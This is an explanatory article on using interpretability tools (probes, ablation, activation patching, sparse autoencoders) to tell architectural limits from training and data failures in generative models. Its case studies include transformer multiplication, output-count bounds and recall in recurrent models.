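# Using model analysis to find architectural weaknesses and training-data limitations in generative models

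## Inside a generative model: parts, tools of analysis and possible sources of failure

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Language models write text, and image generators turn a written prompt into a picture. Both can make mistakes. A language model may get a long multiplication wrong, for example, and an image generator may draw a hand with six fingers. Model analysis is the study of the computation behind an output, which can help explain such mistakes. A developer who knows where the computation went wrong can decide whether to change the network's design, its training or its data.

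Most of the methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as designing better networks.

A network's architecture is the fixed design of its layers, connections and memory. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, and most analysis starts from them.

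### How a model produces text or an image

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one using a sampling rule, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a single run as a series of additions.

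Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The network first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of learned numbers, and this list begins a running total for that position. Each layer then adds to the total twice. The first addition comes from the attention heads, which gather information from other positions. A head compares the vector at position *i* with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights *a* that sum to one, and adds up the transformed vectors in those proportions:

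head output at *i* = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*_V · *W*_O, summed over all positions *j* up to *i*

Here *W*_V and *W*_O are learned matrices. Such a head can add to the vector at "cabinet" the information that a plural noun came earlier. The second addition comes from a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

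Every component only adds to the running total, so a token's score is a sum, with one contribution from each head and each feed-forward layer (leaving aside a normalisation step). An analyst can therefore see how much a given head directly raised or lowered the score of "are".

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. During training, a program takes a real image *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

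*x*_t = √*ā*_t · *x*₀ + √(1 − *ā*_t) · *ε*

The factor *ā*_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, leaving almost nothing of the image. The network receives *x*_t, the step number and usually a text description, and training adjusts its weights to bring its noise estimate close to the noise the program added. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, a fixed rule removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. After tens or hundreds of steps, an image remains. The early steps largely determine the layout and the late steps the fine detail, so an analyst has to specify a denoising step as well as a layer. The network may be a transformer or a convolutional network, which computes each value from a small neighbourhood of the image.

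A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real, and only the generator is used after training.

### Three sources of failure

Learning theory offers a starting point for sorting failures. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, divide the error of a trained network into three parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best function that the architecture can express and the best possible predictor. Optimisation error is the gap, measured on the training sample, between the weights that training reached and the best weights available. Statistical error arises because training uses a finite sample in place of the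 whole distribution. On average, the network's error exceeds the unavoidable minimum by at most

approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error

The theory assumes that the training sample comes from the same distribution as the cases the model will later handle. Real training data often violates this assumption because it omits some things, contains too little of others and includes false statements. For diagnosis, the statistical part therefore has to expand to cover every problem with the data.

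An architecture that cannot represent a task's solution will fail however it is trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) illustrates this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model makes the same prediction for "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two prompts are equally frequent and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", its error rate is at least one half. Transformers also have limits of this kind. In the induction task, a model has to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and repeat the symbol that followed it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this.

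In other cases suitable weights exist, but training does not find them. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, with two layers of four heads each, to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Ordinary training on questions and answers left both this model and a larger one with twelve layers below 1% accuracy. With a different procedure, which showed the intermediate steps at first and gradually removed them, the same small design reached 100%, so the architecture was capable of the task. It is less clear whether the training procedure or the data was at fault, because the successful procedure also supplied richer examples. Bai and colleagues blame a failure to learn dependencies between distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis and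 attributes the distance itself to writing the numbers as a one-dimensional string.

Even a capable, well-trained network can make errors if its training data omits or under-represents what it needs. A model can't infer a person's birthday from a pattern, so it has to learn the date from the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we can expect a language model that has had only its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of non-existent concepts, draws on several earlier studies which found that models fabricate more often about concepts that are rare in their training text. False statements in the data are a separate problem, because a model that fits them well will repeat them.

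A wrong answer alone is compatible with all of these explanations. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. The design could be at fault, because the model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. Training could also have failed to produce a workable method, or the data could contain too few letter-counting questions. Kalai and colleagues favour a weakness of the model over the data as the explanation, because DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, counts letters reliably. Their inference assumes that the two models had similar training data. They leave open the possibility that unfamiliar questions also contributed.

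### The tools, on a network small enough to write out

This example of what analysis can add uses an invented network that completes phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". At the last word, its two attention heads each output a single number. Head 1 outputs +1 if the subject ("key" or "keys") is plural and −1 if it is singular. Head 2 does the same for the nearest noun ("cabinet" or "cabinets"). The two outputs form the activation *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂). The output weights are 0 and 2, so the score of "are" minus the score of "is" equals 0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂.

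| Phrase | *h* | "are" minus "is" | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | (−1, −1) | −2 | is | yes |
| The keys to the cabinets | (+1, +1) | +2 | are | yes |
| The keys to the cabinet | (+1, −1) | −2 | is | no |
| The key to the cabinets | (−1, +1) | +2 | are | no |

One form of attribution changes part of an input and measures the change in the output score. Replacing "keys" with "key" in the third phrase leaves the score at −2, while replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets" moves it from −2 to +2, so the answer depends entirely on the wrong noun. Bai and colleagues applied this method to multiplication by replacing one input digit at a time with a random one, using 1,000 samples for each pair of input position and answer digit. In the network that had failed to learn the task, early digits did not influence the middle digits of the answer as they should have. A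 separate family of methods, which includes influence functions, traces an output to training examples instead of parts of the input.

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from activations. Given activations *h* from many examples and the true value *y* of the quantity for each, a fitting procedure searches for weights *w* such that *w* · *h* = *y*. The analyst then scores the probe's predictions on fresh examples. In the invented network, a probe with *w* = (1, 0) gives the correct grammatical number of the subject for all four phrases, so the network has computed the information it needs even though it answers wrongly.

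The probes in the multiplication study targeted the sum, for each digit of the answer, of the relevant digit products plus the carry from the previous column. In 12 × 34, the tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 with nothing carried in, so the probe should read 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. Bai and colleagues could read this sum far more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

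Ablation means removing or zeroing one part of a network and recording what changes. Setting head 1 to zero changes none of the four scores in the table, while setting head 2 to zero makes every score 0, so the two words tie. Head 2 therefore drives the answers, but removing it does not make them correct. Zero can also be a value that the component never takes in normal use, as it is here, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that conclusions from such unnatural states may mislead. Some researchers substitute the component's average instead, but in the invented network the average is also zero, so only a value from another real input avoids the problem.

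Activation patching supplies such a value. It copies one component's activation from one run into another and measures how much the second run's output changes. Copying head 2's activation from the run on "The keys to the cabinets" into the run on "The keys to the cabinet" raises the score from −2 to +2, and the probability of "are" from 12% to 88%. Copying head 1's activation from the run on "The key to the cabinet" into the same run has no effect.

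For all these tools, the analyst has to name in advance the word, quantity or component to examine. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a large collection of activations but no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than an activation has numbers, and rewrites each activation *z* as a combination of a few of them. Training minimises

‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *α* · (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*_m|)

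where *ẑ* is the reconstruction, *f*₁ to *f*_m are the strengths of the dictionary entries, and *α* sets the price of using them. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second keeps most entries at zero; some versions instead allow only a fixed number of entries to be active. The large dictionary answers to the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features overlap. People, or other language models, then label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the label may be wrong.

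In the invented network, four entries would be enough: plural subject, singular subject, plural nearest noun and singular nearest noun. For "The keys to the cabinet", the entries for plural subject and singular nearest noun are active at strength 1, and together they rebuild (+1, −1) exactly. An analyst who had not thought to look for either noun would learn that the network represents them separately. The analyst would still have to switch off each entry to find out which one matters for the answer.

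The analysis traces the fault to the output weights, which leave head 1 unused. Setting them to 2 and 0 makes all four answers right, so the architecture is not the cause. Whether the cause is the data or the training process depends on the training text. If the text held only phrases in which the two nouns agree, both settings fit it equally well, and adding phrases in which the nouns do not agree would be the remedy. If it already held plenty of those, the training process failed to reach the better weights.

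A different network, whose heads could reach no further back than the word "to", could produce the same table of answers, and no choice of weights would correct its errors. A probe for the subject in that network would do no better than chance on the four phrases. That result would not prove an architectural limit either, since a head with a longer reach may never have learned to attend to the subject.

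### Information that a probe can read and information that the model uses

A probe can perfectly read information in head 1 that has no effect on the output. The same can happen in real networks, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's success as a hypothesis about what a network uses and testing it with an intervention. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes scored considerably above chance even on a property that the researchers had distributed as random noise, which could not have helped with the main task.

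The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, the probe could read the count well from the activations at those positions, but these activations no longer influenced the answer.

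A probe may fail because the information is absent or because the probe cannot read it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present and being readable by a linear probe. In the invented network, *h* fully determines whether the two nouns agree, through the product *h*₁ · *h*₂, yet no linear probe gets this right on all four phrases. A more flexible probe would, but a powerful probe may learn to compute the quantity itself, in which case its success reveals little about what the network had already computed.

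Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the network's main task. Removing the subject's number from the invented network would leave every answer unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a probe for truthfulness in a language model, then ablated different sets of the autoencoder's dictionary entries. Ablating entries chosen partly by how they activated on real inputs changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as ablating the entries whose directions were closest to the probe's.

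## Separating limits of the architecture from failures of training

When a network fails at a task, a developer can train a second network with the same architecture in a different way. If the second network succeeds, suitable weights exist, and the architecture did not cause the first network's failure. If it also fails, the developer has learned little, because a third method might still work. Multiplication of long numbers suits this test well. A program can generate any number of problems and calculate their answers and every intermediate value, so an analyst knows what a successful network ought to compute.

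### Long multiplication, column by column

Number the digits of the two factors from the units upwards, as *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and *b*₀, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. Schoolbook multiplication then produces digit *c*_k of the answer in column *k*:

*s*_k = Σ *a*_i · *b*_j, summed over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*

*ĉ*_k = *s*_k + *r*_(k−1)

*c*_k = *ĉ*_k mod 10

*r*_k = ⌊*ĉ*_k / 10⌋

The sum *s*_k adds the digit products that belong to the column, and *r*_(k−1) is the carry from the previous column, which is zero for the units column. The last digit of *ĉ*_k is *ĉ*_k mod 10, and the carry to the next column is *ĉ*_k divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the digits are *a*₀ = 2, *a*₁ = 1, *b*₀ = 4 and *b*₁ = 3.

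| Column *k* | *s*_k | Carry in | *ĉ*_k | Digit *c*_k | Carry out *r*_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 2·4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 (tens) | 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 1·3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, from the hundreds down, give 408.

With four-digit factors, the middle columns are harder to compute. Column 3 has four products of digits, and its incoming carry depends on six more. Carries can also be as large as 35, which is what column 3 passes on in 9999 × 9999. The running sum *ĉ*_k adds a column's products to its incoming carry, and a network that has computed this sum can produce the digit and the next carry from it alone.

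### One design, two training methods

Bai and colleagues compared a pair of two-layer transformers, both trained from scratch on the same 80,800 multiplication problems with four-digit factors, written with the units first. One was trained in the ordinary way, on only questions and answers. After 13 passes through the data, it got about 1% of answers entirely right, although 81% of its digits were correct, and it had not improved after 60 passes. A larger, twelve-layer network got 80% of its digits right.

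The other network first trained on examples with chain-of-thought, the written intermediate steps between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their total, 408. After each pass through the data, the training program deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any steps.

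By the end of training, both networks had the same design and received questions in the same form, but one solved all 1,000 problems and the other had an error rate of 99%. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain the failure. The perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, which is still far below 99%. This conclusion applies only to four-digit multiplication, because a two-layer network might well be too small to multiply twenty-digit numbers.

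### What the successful network computes

The test shows that good weights exist, but not what they do. Bai and colleagues first measured logit attributions, which are the changes in the output digits' scores when a single input digit is replaced. Correct multiplication produces a recognisable pattern. The input digits *a*_i and *b*_i cannot affect any answer digit below column *i*. The pairs whose products fall in a column affect its digit most, while pairs from lower columns affect it only through the carry, and their influence fades with distance. Of the two networks, only the successful one reproduced this pattern.

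The probes for *ĉ*_k read the activations at the position where the network predicts each digit, after the second layer's attention heads have added their outputs and before its feed-forward layer. The probes are more accurate on the successful network, which indicates that its attention heads have gathered the running sum by this point.

The attention weights suggest how this network assembles the sum. Each first-layer head attends to only two digits at a time and stores information about the pair at the current position. Second-layer heads then collect this information. For example, *c*₂ depends on the products *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, along with the lower products that determine the carry. The first layer stores the digit pairs for *a*₂*b*₀ at the position of *b*₀, those for *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂ at the position of *b*₂, and those for *a*₁*b*₀ and *a*₀*b*₁, which feed the carry,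 at the position of *c*₀. When the network computes *c*₂, two second-layer heads together attend to all three positions.

An attention head forms weighted sums, so its output is not yet a product. A head that gives a share *α* of its attention to *a*_i and the rest to *b*_j outputs

*α* · *A*_i + (1 − *α*) · *B*_j

where *A*_i and *B*_j are the vectors into which the head transforms the two digits. This can give each of the hundred possible digit pairs its own point in space, from which a nonlinear step, presumably in a feed-forward layer, can obtain the product. The digits themselves also have an orderly arrangement in the successful network's last layer. The even digits form one regular pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. The failed network's last layer has no obvious pattern.

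### The stalled digits and the auxiliary loss

Bai and colleagues also tracked each answer digit during ordinary training. The network learned *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₇ almost at once and *c*₂ somewhat later, but it never learned *c*₃ to *c*₆. Eventually only these middle digits still produced error and drove changes to the weights, yet their error stayed level. The researchers conclude that training had settled in a local optimum, a set of weights that small adjustments do not improve. The twelve-layer network also stalled on the middle digits.

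*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also reports learning from the outside inwards, in transformers trained to multiply a 40-digit or 50-digit number by a single digit. The models learned from both ends of the answer at once, whereas a person works from the units upwards. In addition problems, the order of learning followed the strength of the statistical association between input and output digits. The multiplication result is consistent with this explanation, because the ends of a product are easier to predict from a few input digits than the middle is.

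If the missing ingredient was the running sum, then teaching the network to compute it should repair the failure. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear output to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict *ĉ*_k at every answer position. The new training target was

*L* = *L*_LM + *λ* · *L*_aux

where *L*_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, *L*_aux is the squared error in *ĉ*_k, averaged over the two heads and eight digits, and *λ* sets the weight of this auxiliary loss. The two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written intermediate step. (The paper's introduction calls the accuracy perfect, but its results section gives 99%, as does the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*) It again learned the outer digits first, then worked inwards and finished with *c*₅. Its attention patterns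 resembled those of the network trained with disappearing steps, although one head had also learned to attend to all the necessary digits at the same time.

The repair supports the diagnosis more strongly than the probes alone could, because changing the suspected cause removes the failure. It also helps separate a training failure from a limitation of the data. The two factors in the question fully determine *ĉ*_k, so the extra targets add no information to the original problems. They make it easier for training to find a solution that the data already determined. The method requires someone to know the useful intermediate value in advance, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their version applies only to this task.

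### Solutions that a network can represent but not learn

There is a proof that such a gap exists for one simpler task, parity, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. Each input is a list of *n* numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of *k* of them. The learner has to find out which *k*. A guess that includes all but one of the right positions predicts the output no better than chance, so a nearly correct solution gives training no signal to build on.

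Huang and colleagues start from an earlier theorem that turns this into a limit on learning. The theorem covers any procedure that adjusts weights step by step using slightly inaccurate gradients, which determine the direction of each adjustment. If the numbers of examples and steps grow only polynomially with *n*, the procedure can end up with nearly the same error as a model that always outputs zero.

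Intermediate steps remove the obstacle. For example, the product of eight numbers can be computed as four products of pairs, then two products of those results, then one. Huang and colleagues first train with every level of this tree visible, then hide the levels one at a time, from the bottom up. They prove that, for a product of *k* numbers, a transformer with log₂ *k* layers (three in this example) learns the task in log₂ *k* stages from a polynomial number of examples. After training, it answers in a single run without writing any steps. The proof concerns a simplified transformer in which attention depends only on position and a fixed function performs each multiplication. It shows that weights that solve a task can exist even when ordinary training fails to find them, but it does not prove that this happens in decimal multiplication.

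A task can also require both more data and a larger model. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to answer questions that chain two, three or four facts, such as who employs someone's teacher, without written reasoning. The models could learn to do this, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. If a model of this kind fails on chains of four, it may have seen too few examples or have too few layers, and success on chains of two would not show which.

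### A change in the way the numbers are written

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, October 2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million multiplications of four-digit numbers, with no intermediate targets, and varied only the format. The network got 1% of answers right when the digits were written next to one another, while three training runs with a space between digits reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The networks trained with spaces learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, but the network trained without spaces never learned the middle digits.

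They then used activation patching to test whether the network relies on an internal carry. For column 3, they paired problems that had the same or nearly the same column sum *s*₃, but a carry of 10 in one and 5 in the other. If *s*₃ is 47, the correct digit is 7 with a carry of 10 and 2 with a carry of 5. The network predicts each digit from the space before it, so they copied the activation at that space from the run with carry 5 into the run with carry 10. Copying it after the third of the six layers changed the answer to the digit implied by the smaller carry in 46% of cases. This rose to 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth.

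Since the two problems share *s*₃, the patch may have transferred either the carry or the whole running sum *ĉ*₃. Either way, it provides causal evidence, which the probes and attention maps in the earlier study could not. But the mechanism differs between columns. For column 4, copying the activation at the digit's own space after the fifth layer worked in only 15% of cases, because the network first assembles that carry at the neighbouring answer position.

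The jump from 1% to 89% is a weaker success for the same architecture, because each space gives the network another position at which to compute, so the spaced version performs more computation on each problem. Satariyan and colleagues suspect that the spaces help because each digit gets a position with no other function. They have not yet tested whether the extra computation or easier alignment of the columns explains the improvement instead. They also trained the version without spaces only once. The success of the two-layer network cannot make up for this missing evidence, because that network wrote its answers from the units upwards, while this one starts with the highest digit, which depends on carries from the lower digits.

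Adding spaces roughly doubled the number of tokens between any two digits, yet accuracy rose, so distance in tokens can't fully explain the difficulty.

### Wei's objection: the distance comes from the notation

Zichao Wei argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication involves no long-range dependency. A person doing long multiplication on paper combines only neighbouring entries. On this view, distant digits have to interact only because researchers write the factors in a line and require a transformer to produce the answer after a fixed number of layers. Wei calls such a difficulty a mirage if another combination of representation and architecture removes it and gives a simpler rule that generalises better.

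The demonstration uses binary numbers. A program places the product *a*_i · *b*_j in row *i* and column *j* of a grid, with empty rows below for carries. At each step, values move diagonally down towards the first column, where every entry keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1, and the first column develops as follows:

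(1, 1, 0, 0) → (1, 2, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 2, 0) → (1, 0, 0, 1)

Read from the units upwards, the last list is the binary form of 9. No step uses anything outside a cell's immediate neighbourhood.

Wei trained a convolutional network with 321 parameters to imitate one such step, then applied it repeatedly, rounding the cells to whole numbers each time. The training numbers had two to six bits, but the network was exact on all 50 random pairs of 4,096-bit numbers. It needed 4,106 steps for them.

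This result shows that multiplication does not require long-range connections in every representation. It is weaker evidence about why the transformers failed, because the convolutional network had an easier task. Its input already contained every digit product, whereas the first layer of the successful transformer has to find the digits that belong together. It was trained on correct intermediate states, each paired with the correct next state, while ordinary training on questions and answers does not provide this guidance. It could also take more steps for longer numbers, while a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Binary digits simplify the arithmetic further, and Wei concedes that decimal carries may need a more elaborate encoding.

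Wei's own comparison shows that the grid alone is not sufficient. Wei gave the same input and training to five other networks, including transformers with 6,625 parameters. All of them reportedly predicted single steps with 100% accuracy but fell to 0% on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes this to the networks being unable to repeat the learned step stably. For example, a transformer's attention weights depend on the size of the grid, so a pattern learned on small grids turns into noise on larger ones. One of the five networks processes each cell in isolation and cannot track values that move between cells, so its reported 100% raises doubts about how Wei measured single-step accuracy. If the comparison holds, the success depended on an architecture matched to the grid. Wei accepts this and treats representation and architecture as a single choice.

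The two diagnoses are therefore largely compatible. For a transformer that receives its digits in a line and must answer directly, the middle digits depend on many separate positions, and ordinary training did not find the weights that combine them. Another representation can remove the need to combine those positions. Besides changing the layers or the training, developers can therefore change the form in which the network receives the problem.

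### A limit that no training data can remove

None of these experiments found a multiplication task that the transformer's design made impossible. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive a limit of a different kind, which holds whatever the model learns. They make three assumptions:

- The network represents each position of a prompt by *d* numbers, and the resulting vectors stay within a distance *r* of zero.
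- Its precision is finite, so it treats all vectors in a small cube of side *ε* as identical.
- The program always picks the most probable next token, so every prompt has exactly one continuation.

The rest is counting. Prompts that the network cannot distinguish lead to the same output, so there cannot be more outputs than distinguishable prompts. For a prompt of *m* vectors, their number is at most

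(1 + 2*r*/*ε*)^(*d*·*m*)

A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*^*n* different sequences of length *n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed number. Some sequences must be out of reach once

*n* > *m* · *d* · ln(1 + 2*r*/*ε*) / ln *V*

and beyond this length, the largest possible share of reachable sequences shrinks by a factor of *V* with every further token.

Suppose that *d* = 2, *r* = 1, *ε* = 0.5, *m* = 3 and *V* = 10. The network can then produce at most 5⁶ = 15,625 different outputs. That is enough for all 10,000 sequences of four tokens, but for at most 16% of those with five tokens and 1.6% of those with six. Training can change which sequences are reachable, but it can't raise the bound set by the network's dimensions and precision. Random sampling can't reliably produce the other sequences either, because a sequence that is unreachable under the third assumption never has a probability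 above one half. Similar counting arguments show that recall is limited in recurrent models, which have to fit all earlier input into a memory of fixed size.

Meyer and colleagues tested the formula on existing language models. They froze each model's weights and searched for *m* prompt vectors that would make it generate a given text of *n* tokens exactly, a procedure called cramming. The vectors did not have to correspond to real words. With *m* between 1 and 5, the success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded rose almost exactly in proportion to *m*, as the formula predicts.

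The predicted lengths were less accurate. Across seven models, the formula allowed between 7.8 and 20.4 times as many tokens per prompt vector as the models achieved on natural text. The gap narrowed to between 4.6 and 10.8 times after the researchers accounted for the space the vectors occupy and the unequal regions that lead to different tokens. The gap would be wider for random strings, at least in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, which reproduced them only at shorter lengths. As in the multiplication experiments, a failed search may mean that no suitable prompt exists or that gradient descent did not find it.

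The researchers also connect their theory with copying, a task on which transformers often fail when the text is long. They trained models to repeat random strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and collapsed beyond a length that differed between models. This sudden drop resembles the theoretical one, but there is no numerical match between predicted and measured copying lengths. The researchers compared results closely with the formula only for cramming.

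A prompt for copying grows with the string, so Meyer and colleagues rely here on a second theorem, which covers prompts of any length. It makes a stronger assumption about precision, that the network cannot distinguish two prompts if the overall distributions of their vectors are close enough, as they would be if a single token differed in an extremely long text. The number of possible outputs is then finite, even with no limit on prompt length. However, with *d* = 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2*r*/*ε* as low as 1, the bound does not exclude any sequence shorter than about 10³⁰⁰ tokens. The true limit may be far lower, but the theorem does not predict a collapse at the lengths in the experiment, and the researchers leave testing the theorem empirically to future work.

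Insufficient training is a simpler explanation for the copying failures, since the models were trained only on strings of up to 50 tokens. There may be no general way to tell in advance how much training is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for a class of transformers that do not round numbers inside the attention calculation, no learning algorithm can decide whether the model has been trained on enough data to handle longer inputs. The same-architecture test could still settle individual cases. If a model trained on strings of 200 tokens can copy strings of lengths at which the current one fails, the limit on output sequences did not cause that failure.

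## Why models with a fixed-size memory fail to recall

A transformer's memory grows with its input. For every token, each attention head stores a key vector and a value vector. To process a later token, the head compares that token's query vector with the stored keys and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. After 10,000 tokens, each head holds 10,000 key-value pairs and must compare the next token's query with every key. A recurrent language model instead keeps a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it after each token. The work per token stays constant, but the state has to hold everything the model will use from the earlier text.

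State space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent models of this kind. Leaving out a term that passes the input straight through, one layer computes

*Z*_t = *A*_t · *Z*_(t−1) + *B*_t · *x*_t

*y*_t = *C*_t · *Z*_t

where *x*_t is the input for token *t*, *Z*_t is the state and *y*_t is the output. In Mamba, the current input determines the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*, so the layer can learn which information to store and how quickly to let it fade.

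Recurrent models can predict ordinary text about as well as comparable transformers and still do much worse when they have to repeat something from earlier in the input. The fixed size of their state limits how much they can recall, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 trace much of the gap to the way these models combine neighbouring tokens and to their training.

### How an induction head recalls a value

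Associative recall is the task of returning the value paired with a given key earlier in the input. In the sequence A 3 B 7 A, the letters are keys and the digits are values, so the next token should be 3. A program draws new pairs at random for each example, so a model cannot memorise them during training. In ordinary text, the same ability helps a model complete an unusual name the second time it appears.

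Transformers solve the task with an induction head, which depends on a second head in an earlier layer. The earlier head attends from each position to the previous one and records the token there.

| Position | Token | Recorded by the earlier head | Matches a query for "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | 3 | previous token was A | yes |
| 3 | B | previous token was 3 | no |
| 4 | 7 | previous token was B | no |
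| 5 | A | previous token was 7 | no |

At position 5, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A, and compares it with these records. Only position 2 matches. The head copies the token 3 from that position into the running total at position 5, which raises the score of 3 as the next token.

A single-layer model has no earlier layer to make the records the head needs. A head at position 5 could find the earlier A, but the vector there contains no information about the next token. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, measured 2% accuracy for a one-layer transformer on a version of the task, and making the network wider did not help. Accuracy rose to 99% when they computed the key vectors with a short convolution. This small learned filter mixes each token's vector with those of its neighbours, so it can replace the missing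 first head.

### Storing pairs in a fixed state

Linear attention is a close relative of the state space model that makes the storage easy to follow. It drops the softmax function from ordinary attention (called softmax attention from here on), so a layer can add up all its entries in advance instead of keeping them apart:

*S*_t = *S*_(t−1) + *k*_t · *v*_t

Here *k*_t is the key vector and *v*_t the value vector, and a query *q* retrieves *q* · *S*_t. Suppose values are single numbers and the key vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Storing the pairs A 3 and B 7 gives the state 3 · (1, 0) + 7 · (0, 1) = (3, 7). The query (1, 0) then returns 3, the value stored for A.

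Stored pairs interfere with each other whenever their key vectors are not perpendicular. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular directions, so a third pair, C 5, must interfere with at least one of the first two. If the key vector for C is (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (3, 7) + 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 11). The query for A now returns 6 instead of 3, the query for B returns 11 instead of 7, and the query for C returns 12.4 instead of 5.

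DeltaNet, another recurrent design, reduces the interference with the delta rule. Before writing a pair, it reads the value the state returns for that key, then writes only the difference between the new value and that one. For C, the state (3, 7) returns 7.4, so the layer adds 5 − 7.4 = −2.4 times the key vector, which gives (1.56, 5.08). The query for C then returns exactly 5. A and B return 1.56 and 5.08, which are still wrong but closer to 3 and 7 than they were without the delta rule.

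The example assumes that the key and the value arrive together. In a real sequence, A and 3 are separate tokens, so the network has to combine them before it writes anything. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe a minimal circuit in which Mamba's short convolution does this. It places each token next to its predecessor, and the state stores the pair with the predecessor as the address. The output for a query *q* is then

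*y* = Σ *x*_τ · ⟨*x*_(τ−1), *q*⟩, summed over all positions *τ* so far

where the brackets measure the similarity of two token vectors. For A 3 B 7 A, the only term with a matching predecessor is the one for 3. This is the calculation of an induction head, carried out in a single layer.

### How many pairs fit

A counting argument like the one for output sequences in the previous section gives an upper limit. Take a state of 256 numbers with 16 bits each, or 4,096 bits in total, and let every value be one of 1,024 tokens, which takes 10 bits to specify. There are 2^(10*n*) possible lists of *n* values. To recall all of them without error, the model needs a different state for each list, so

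10 · *n* ≤ 4,096

and *n* can be at most 409. This holds for every update rule and every training method, even if someone supplies the keys for free and the state has to store only the values.

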